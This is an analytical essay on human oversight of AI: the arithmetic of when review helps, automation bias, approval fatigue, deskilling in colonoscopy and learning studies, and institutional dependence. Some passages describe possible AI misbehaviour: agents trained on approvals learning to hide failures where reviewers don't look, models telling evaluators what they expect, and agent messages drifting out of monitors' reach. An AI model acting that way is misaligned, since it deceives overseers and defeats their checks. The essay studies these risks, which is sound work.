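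Even a perfect reviewer can raise accuracy by at most 1 − *p*, which is one percentage point for a machine that is right 99% of the time. A reviewer who catches half of that machine's errors will lower overall accuracy if they also overturn more than about one in 200 of its correct answers. This limit is stricter when there are more than two possible answers, because someone who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

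### Costs, disasters and misuse

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but in most serious work some do far more harm than others. Suppose letting a wrong answer through does 50 times as much harm as reversing a right one. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the person needs to be only about twice as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, rather than 99 times as likely. This is a good reason to have a person review decisions that nobody can undo, but a poor reason to have her approve everything.

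A reviewer's record on a machine's ordinary mistakes is weak evidence of how well she would handle a rare disaster of a kind she has never seen, and nobody can measure her record on something that happens once in 100,000 cases. She may do better than her average suggests. For instance, a competent amateur's advice to KataGo would be worthless in nearly every game, but it would be decisive when the program fails to detect that its ring of stones is about to be captured.

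The calculation doesn't cover deliberate misuse. If a fraudster tells an AI agent to move money and it does so flawlessly, it has made no error in the sense that *p* measures. A comparison of accuracy would therefore leave out the value of a bank clerk who refuses to send the payment. The law may also require a person to review a decision, whatever the result of the calculation.

None of these points justifies routine human review of a very accurate machine when its errors are frequent enough to count and about equally serious. In that case, whether review helps depends entirely on *d* and *f*, which are facts about people.

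### People and machines together

Many experiments on human review compare the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, though most do not report *d* and *f*. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 estimates from 106 experiments that made this comparison between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference in Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which statisticians usually call a small effect.

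People working with machines did better than people working alone, by 0.64, but adding a person often did not improve on the machine's own performance.

When people outperformed the machine, the combination beat both, and beat people alone by 0.46. When the machine outperformed people, the combination did much better than people alone but fell short of the machine by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's work, which used the same screen layout, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81%, and people with the AI 90%. The combined error rate for birds was 10%, compared with 27% for the AI alone, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes.

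Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that skill matters so much because people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. This fits the arithmetic well, because someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one can't tell which of the machine's answers to override.

The results varied enormously between experiments. The benchmark is also demanding, because it compares each combination with whichever of the two, person or machine, turned out to do better alone in that experiment, while a hospital has to decide in advance whether to rely on its program or its doctors. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's advice, so the finding is mostly about that arrangement. Only three experiments gave people and machines separate parts of a task, and the average gain there, 0.22, could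 not be distinguished from zero. Combinations also did better when people were creating something, such as a text or an image, than when they were choosing among fixed options.

The experiments all predate the current generation of AI systems, so the exact numbers are dated, but they don't obviously understate what a human check adds. As machines overtake people at more tasks, more tasks fall into the group where adding a person lowered the score.

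*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises two studies by Fernandes and colleagues in which 698 people solved logic problems like those in law school admission tests. In the first, access to a language model raised scores by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4. A reviewer who overrates her work this way has little reason to check it again. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations from an AI made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

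People also reject advice they should take. In a study of 249 participants that Koch cites, those who overestimated their own ability tended to do this, so their *f* was too high. Von Zahn and colleagues found that explanations can improve people's decisions about when to delegate if they show where the machine's reasoning differs from the person's own. Vaccaro and colleagues had found no significant benefit from explanations on average, but the two findings are compatible because the average effect of good and bad explanations can easily be near zero.

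### Automation bias and cognitive surrender

Automation bias lowers *d*. It can lead a person to carry out a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. People rely on the machine because checking takes effort and the machine has usually been right before. They also often see its answer before forming their own, and then tend to start their reasoning from it. Much of this reliance is sensible, because someone who follows a machine that is right 95% of the time will do well. Automation bias is the part that persists even when other evidence shows that a particular answer is wrong.

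Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" for something broader: adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and no longer reasoning about the question. They tested it in three experiments with 1,372 people, who each worked on seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

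In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random and stated with equal confidence. People who worked alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers than the people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

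The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third paid some people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. Shaw and Nave report how often people rejected the chatbot's answers after consulting it, which gives rough values for the formula. Review raises accuracy only while *p* is below *d*/(*d* + *f*), the limit shown in the last column.

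| Condition in Shaw and Nave | Wrong answers rejected (*d*) | Right answers rejected (*f*) | Review helps only if the machine's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 73% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 56% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | 46% |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 62% |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 84% |

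Pay and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers. People also rejected right answers slightly less often than before, so they had not become more suspicious in general. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and at those rates they would have lowered the accuracy of a machine that was right 90% of the time. The true limits are probably lower than the table suggests, because people could type in any answer to the puzzles, and someone who rejected a wrong number could replace it with another wrong one.

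The hurried group rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, though some of these people may simply have run out of time.

Some of this may not be surrender, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give unaided. Somebody who would have said "ten cents" anyway counts as having followed bad advice. The substantial drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is therefore better evidence of surrender than the fact that people accepted 80% of the wrong answers.

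In the same experiment, access to a chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot of any quality, they would do better with it than alone as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. So a chatbot can be well worth consulting even though its user is bad at catching its mistakes. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments demonstrate cognitive surrender cleanly but do not show how people use AI in ordinary life.

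A reviewer can also pass a case to someone else instead of deciding it, but AI advice seems to discourage that too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that few people write about online, so that their language model would nearly always get them wrong.

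In the first experiment, people without the model declined 36% of the time and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a repeat with answers written in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. A later experiment also measured confidence. With no money at stake, access to the model raised average confidence from about 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

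Payment partly undid the effect. People could earn ten cents for a right answer, lose ten for a wrong one, or decline to answer without losing anything. When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of these terms before every question, those with the model consulted it on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They also declined more often, but still only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people who faced the same stakes without the model. Most kept answering, although answering lost them money on average. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, and the results were much the same.

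The films were a deliberately unfair test. Three leading models the researchers tried got most of the details right, though all failed on the hardest question. The experiments therefore show how people behave when a machine is confidently wrong, but they don't measure how often that happens.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people learn from a bad adviser's record only if somebody tells them the right answers. Students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four discussions, the model was always right for some students and always wrong for others.

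In an experiment with 420 students, the model always argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which the student had already answered correctly and with great confidence. Among students who learned the correct answer after every conversation, the model talked 67% out of their answer if it had been right on the first four questions, and 21% if it had been wrong on them. Among students who received no such feedback, it persuaded 38% if it had been right and 48% if it had been wrong. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, but these students showed no sign of having learned to distrust a model that had misled them four times.

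In these experiments, trust began high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. People changed 42% of their answers when the model could argue for its answer in conversation, and 17% when it only stated the answer. Jones and colleagues had instructed the model to persuade, which most products do not do, and four questions gave people little experience with it. Still, the conditions without feedback resemble much real work. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether a scan showed cancer, and a manager who rejects a job applicant on a program's advice will probably never find out whether the applicant would have been good. A reviewer who is less capable than the machine is also poorly placed to work out the right answer alone.

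### Approval fatigue

AI agents often need a person's approval before each step. Approval fatigue sets in when she has approved so many requests that she stops paying close attention. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, and one in 2,000 would do harm. If she takes two minutes to read each request properly, she spends nearly seven hours a day reading and finds a harmful one, on average, every ten days. If she clicks "approve" immediately, she gets those hours back, and on most days nothing bad happens.

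Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of current agents makes this worse. Checking the final result is not enough, because an agent can delete files or leak data along the way, and nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance. Somebody therefore has to supervise the agent while it works, usually the user, who has her own job to finish and wants the agent to keep moving. The record she is supposed to follow is long, arrives faster than she can read, and may be misleading about why the agent acted as it did. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

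The main argument is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who mostly approves work done by other people or machines gets less practice at doing it, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described for industrial automation in 1983. The reviewer also loses track of the situation, and is then least prepared in the rare case when they have to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training can create a feedback loop. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that a system did well. A tired reviewer approves plans that sound confident, read smoothly and are easy to skim, so training on her approvals can produce more such plans, which are harder to scrutinise, even if no developer intends this. The machine's objective has then become approval, while its makers wanted correct actions that somebody had examined. Wiener worried about the same sort of mismatch.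 An agent that can predict what its reviewer will not inspect could also learn to leave its failures there.

This loop is plausible but remains a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment of their own and call for research on how reviewers' abilities change in real use. Much of their evidence comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation.

They propose six groups of remedies:

- Friction at important moments. The reviewer might have to record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind.
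- Fewer and better-chosen decisions. The agent works freely within set limits, presents related actions together for review, and leaves routine checks to software.
- Monitoring of the review itself, for instance by planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, or by noticing that she approves complicated plans as quickly as simple ones.
- Training, including regular practice at the task without AI.
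- Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work.
- Roles in which the reviewer is competent, does not gain from approving, and is not under pressure to approve as much as possible.

Planted errors are especially useful because they measure *d* directly, but they could mislead an employer who counts only how many of them a reviewer catches. A reviewer who knows she is being tested may reject more of everything, so she catches more planted errors while her *f* rises and her decisions get worse. The employer needs to track both *d* and *f*. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data against staff. They also note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI, which gives companies a commercial reason not to build them.

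They answer three opposing views. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that a tired reviewer may not read a better log, and that explanations can increase trust when they should not. The third is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have trained machines to pursue what people want. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that machines trained on people's preferences inherit those people's weaknesses.

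The reply about adaptation is the weakest of these, since Jones and colleagues found that people do adjust when they get prompt feedback, and an employer could supply more of it. The reply about oversight becoming unnecessary is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves out the limit on what review can add. If an agent is right 99.95% of the time, even a rested, skilled and well-paid reviewer can raise its accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points. The reason to keep her is then the harm that a single bad action could do. That favours proposals that save her attention for irreversible actions over those that only keep her alert through hundreds of trivial ones.

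### Systems that people understand less and less

A reviewer can reject wrong answers selectively only if she has some idea of what one looks like. In a 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warn that people are running out of time to understand AI. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) quotes their central claim that, without sustained effort, people may come to depend on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide".

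The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai lists the three trends behind the warning. AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems in ways that make it hard for people to understand why the resulting systems behave as they do. Groups of AI systems interact, and their communication may drift away from human language. AI systems also learn a great deal about people from their online interactions, including their fear, uncertainty and need for belonging, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*.

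All three trends could weaken review. A person who doesn't know why a system reached its answer has less information for deciding whether to reject it. If agents stop writing to each other in ordinary language, monitors that read their messages will stop working. Those messages were also a large part of the evidence investigators had after the July break-in at Hugging Face. A system with detailed information about its reviewer could present a bad proposal in the form she is most likely to accept. According to Tech Edition's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping*, Horvitz and West are also concerned that future models might give evaluators the answers they expect, so standard benchmarks would need to be supplemented with assessments closer to real conditions.

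The editorial also raises what it calls a subtler possibility, that people will gradually lose interest in understanding these systems. The experiments on AI advice give this some support, but they lasted only minutes and had people answer puzzles and film questions. An editorial can't show that a profession will lose interest over decades.

People do not always have to understand a machine to check its work. When an AI system writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a computer can check the proof however the system found it, even if no mathematician could have found it. This check can be close to perfect even when the machine is far better than the person using it, because verifying a proof is much easier than producing one. Someone still has to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove. Most of the decisions that worry the critics, such as whom to hire or whether to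 operate, have no such test.

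## How relying on machines weakens human skill

Deskilling is a risk for others besides reviewers who mostly approve a machine's work. Experts losing a skill and beginners never acquiring it are separate effects that require different evidence. People used to instant help may also give up sooner on problems they could have solved.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation weakens operators' skills, with examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers often see operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators end up monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

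Operators who take over from an automated system need skills that monitoring it does not maintain. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new output level smoothly, with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Operators also take over when something has gone wrong and the usual actions may not work, so they need to be more skilled than average at a time when they are probably less skilled.

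People are also slow to recall knowledge they rarely use. Operators learn how an industrial plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in when an alarm sounds does not have this time to prepare.

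She also saw that the damage could take a generation to appear. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had mostly run them by hand, and the new systems were "riding on their skills". Their successors would have no such experience. A plant or hospital can look safe for years after it automates because its staff learned the job before automation.

Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, asking him to check its decisions as it makes them gives him what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

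In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in each shift, simulator practice where that is impossible, and automatic shutdown for processes that can be stopped at little cost. But an aircraft cannot shut down in flight, and nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has foreseen. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

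Bainbridge relied on other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own. The best-known test of her argument on experienced professionals came from medicine four decades later.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of performance, and patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer cancers later. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, they used the system on some days but not on others, so researchers could see how doctors who were used to it worked without it.

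*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI before and after an AI system was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in about the three months before the system arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

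Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors come to rely on the AI's marks and become less motivated and less focused without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when AI was helping them. This makes the explanation plausible, but the experiment doesn't show whether the habit persists once the AI is switched off.

The study cannot establish the cause because it did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. All the clinics began using AI within about three weeks of each other, so its effect cannot be separated from the effects of anything else that changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study period rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The patients from the waiting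 lists may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) raises the missing inspection times and adds that the published account doesn't make clear how patients were selected. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they only divided patients into those under 60 and the rest, which is crude because age strongly affects adenomas. Zhou thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed in other ways too.

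The study's other results are mixed. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced. They could have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the patients could have changed, though after adjustment the difference could also be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed at about 0.06, which suggests the patients had not become healthier, since healthier patients would presumably have had fewer of those too. But that comparison rests on only about 90 advanced adenomas in total, so I would not give it much weight.

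Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The two clinics with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

If the decline is real, part of the AI's apparent benefit may come from doctors getting worse at working without it. In the later months in Poland, the detection rate was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit in the same way, because the doctors working without AI in those trials had been weakened by using it at other times. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether those doctors had used AI at all in each trial.

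### Replies, and evidence from Japan and Norway

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and can put their attention elsewhere. A doctor who no longer searches every frame for growths might take more care to expose the whole bowel lining or to judge which growths matter. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the unaided ability they still need for when the AI is missing or misleading. They recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it off.

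This is plausible, but the Polish study contains no evidence that it happened, because Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else.

Two Israeli doctors, Levartovsky and Kopylov, worry more about trainees, who may learn to look for the AI's marks instead of growths. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori accept that the evidence on trainees is thin. They describe their study as a way of generating hypotheses, with proper trials still to come.

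A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one hospital for three years, with detection software in half of its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved faster than before, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. The study ran much longer than the Polish one, but it was also observational and covered only one hospital.

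*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, points out that doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, detection rates could hold steady while patients did worse. But invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so the difference might equally mean that the matching had failed to make the two groups of patients alike.

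*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, provides the best comparison so far. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a convenient substitute for the adenoma rate. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.

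The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The AI clearly helped them while it was on. After adjusting for differences between doctors, the researchers found no measurable gain or loss of skill between the first and last phases. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which limits what the study can show about beginners. The six experienced doctors' rates barely changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

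This is evidence against a large and general loss of skill, but it does not refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That range is compatible with their detection rate falling from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland, or rising to about 31%. Counting only polyps of 5 mm or more could also hide a loss that mainly affects detection of the smallest growths. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and there was no comparison group that never used AI.

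### Learning with answers at hand

Experiments on learning can randomly assign people to use AI, which the hospital studies of skill loss did not do. But these experiments usually involve simpler tasks and last only minutes.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had a sidebar chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-5 and already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave both groups the same three problems to solve alone. The second trial repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission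 test.

| Trial in Liu and colleagues | People analysed | Test problems solved, after AI / never had AI | Test problems skipped, after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who could not solve at least three of the 12 practice problems, but someone with the chatbot could meet that requirement by copying its answers. The rule so removed more weak participants from the group without AI, which made that group look better. The second trial fixed this with a short test before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. With three test problems each, that is about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The effect is small,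 though it came from a session of about 15 minutes.

The evidence that people gave up sooner is that they skipped more problems. Liu and colleagues read a skip as a decision not to try, because people could skip or guess without penalty. The difference in skipping was statistically significant in the first and third trials but not in the second. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a chatbot answers in seconds, ordinary effort starts to feel unusually slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. People might also have skipped more problems because they were irritated at losing the chatbot without warning.

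How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second trial, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who were never given a chatbot. Those who asked for answers also skipped 13% of the problems, while those who asked for hints skipped 5%.

But people chose how to use the chatbot. The remaining 12% said they had not used it, and they solved 89%, while the comparison group solved 77%. Neither group had used AI, so AI cannot explain that gap. People who ignore an available chatbot are probably more able or more determined in ways the short first test did not detect, and people who ask it for answers may be less so. Some of the apparent harm from asking for answers may therefore come from differences that existed before anyone used the chatbot.

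The trials have other limits. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and people may try harder when something depends on the result. The test came immediately afterwards, so the trials cannot show whether any effect lasted until the next day. The fraction trials also cannot cleanly separate losing a skill from failing to build one, because people without the chatbot had just practised on the same kind of problem and many people with it had not.

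In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) paid 124 people for correctly arranging six objects in order from a list of logical clues. Participants worked alone first, then for 20 minutes with or without AI help, then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request to the AI revealed the correct place of one object but deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points.

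Every group improved on average, so this was a study of slower learning, not lost skill. People without AI increased their speed by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. The difference between having no AI and having cheap help is suggestive but not statistically significant by the usual standard. In the final phase, all the groups were equally accurate, but people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had received none.

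Wu and colleagues then found that learning was not associated with the number of requests for help, once they adjusted for initial ability, but was associated with the share of time people worked on a puzzle before asking. In their model, each additional minute of independent work, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. The estimates are uncertain, with the interval only just excluding zero, and people again chose for themselves how long to try. Still, the result is consistent with the difference between hints and answers in Liu and colleagues' second trial.

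Studies in more realistic settings have found similar effects. Liu and colleagues report that when Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high school students help from GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, the students later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor the students partly reduced the harm. In programming, Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which found that AI help can weaken people's grasp of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, which programmers need to check code written by AI. Some ways of using the AI preserved learning.

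Some evidence suggests that AI may instead help beginners build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. The study covered only six doctors, so the difference may be due to the trainees rather than the training. Still, an AI that marks growths on the screen as a trainee watches could well teach her to recognize them.

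### Go players and calculators

Go is the clearest case of people improving because of a superhuman machine. Shin and colleagues found in 2023 that professional players made better decisions after programs stronger than any human appeared. The players became more skilful even though they could have relied on the programs instead of thinking for themselves.

The way Go professionals use the programs probably explains much of this result. They study with a program between games but have to play alone, so their results show whether they have learned anything, and their income and reputation depend on their unaided skill. A doctor or programmer can usually use the machine for the real task, and the employer cares about the finished job, whoever did it. The Go result shows that superhuman machines need not weaken people, but it is little evidence about workplaces where nobody ever has to perform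 without the machine.

The type of help may also matter. Wu and colleagues cite a chess study by Poulidis and others in which the effect of AI depended on whether it prescribed a move or only directed the player's attention.

Another reply is that people do lose skills, but that this is not always bad. Because of calculators, most adults no longer need to do long division by hand, and few people regard this as a disaster. Van de Sande and colleagues mention calculators and autopilot together as tools that people learned to trust. But a pilot may have to take over from an autopilot in an emergency, which almost never happens with a calculator. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

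### When a lost skill matters

A lost skill matters if somebody will need it when the machine fails. Suppose a plant's control system fails once a week and the operator mishandles one failure in 100. The plant then has an accident about every two years. If engineers improve the system so that it fails only once in ten years, the operator will get almost no practice, but even if he mishandles every failure, accidents will be five times rarer. A smaller improvement could make accidents more common. If the system fails every ten weeks and the operator, with less practice, mishandles one failure in five, the plant will have an accident about once a year, twice as often as with the original system.

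A fairly reliable machine can be more dangerous than one that fails often, because people get little practice at handling its failures but still have to handle some. In general, automation reduces accidents only if it cuts the number of failures by a larger factor than it raises the share that people mishandle. This calculation assumes that all accidents are equally bad. By Bainbridge's argument, the remaining failures may also be the worst ones, in which case automation has to cut failures by an even larger factor.

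A lost skill also matters when somebody has to check the machine's work, even if the machine never breaks down. The radiologist described earlier caught 30 of the program's mistakes and wrongly reversed 19 correct readings, which spared the hospital 11 errors. If she falls out of practice and catches only 15, while still reversing 19, the hospital has four more errors than it would with the program alone, even though the program is as accurate as before.

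Even when the AI is working normally, a doctor performing a colonoscopy needs to check that the bowel has been inspected thoroughly. Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current systems do not warn a doctor who has left part of the bowel lining out of view or finished the inspection too quickly. A doctor who only waits for the AI to mark growths can therefore miss those that the camera never captured.

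In the Polish study, doctors using AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, against 28.4% for the same doctors unaided a few months earlier. An unnamed expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists, imagined someone answering the study with "who cares if more cancer is identified". That would be a good answer if doctors using AI clearly did better than doctors had done before, but in Poland they did not.

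Some skills matter because people need them to learn others. Liu and colleagues argue that a pupil who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even though a calculator can do fractions. An adult who already understands fractions loses less by leaving them to a calculator. This is a reason to be stricter about AI in schools than in offices, even if a chatbot has the same effect on pupils and adults in a 15-minute experiment.

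Calculators pass these tests fairly well. They seldom fail, and a person can usually catch a mistyped number with a rough estimate. Users therefore only need to keep the ability to estimate, which is a much smaller skill than the long division the calculator replaced. For other machines, too, the ability worth preserving may be narrower than the whole job, but someone has to identify it before the people who have it retire.

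Doctors who work without AI to preserve their skill may find fewer adenomas. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. If those figures are right, a doctor who switched the AI off for one examination in ten would lower her average detection rate by about 0.8 percentage points, and the entire loss would fall on the patients she examined without it. That might be justified if it prevented a six-point decline in her unaided skill, but nobody has shown that occasional practice would do so. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

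## When institutions can no longer do without the machine

An institution can keep the legal right to turn off a machine long after it has lost the practical ability to do so. A hospital can replace a doctor who has lost the skill of reading scans as long as it can hire someone who still has it. Once hospitals everywhere have given that work to machines, there may be nobody left to hire. The hospital's board or regulator could still legally order the machine off, but the scans would then go unread.

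### How a useful machine becomes indispensable

A hypothetical insurer has a machine settle its claims. The machine is faster than the claims staff and makes fewer mistakes, so customers are better off. Rival insurers buy similar machines and cut their premiums, and any insurer that still settles claims by hand has to follow them or lose its customers. The first insurer then lets most of its claims staff go, because shareholders see no reason to pay people for work the machine does better. Nobody updates the manual procedures, and after a few years nobody can follow them. Meanwhile, garages, hospitals and banks connect their own systems to the machine and come to rely on payment within minutes. If the regulator now orders the insurer to switch the machine off, garages cannot pay their mechanics and families with flooded houses wait for months. The regulator still has all the powers it started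 with, but using them would do more harm than most of the faults it might find.

Competition drives much of this dependence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a firm can copy a trained machine for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also owe their staff minimum wages, safe workplaces and social security contributions, and owe almost nothing comparable for a machine. Firms that insist on close human oversight would therefore tend to fall behind firms that don't.

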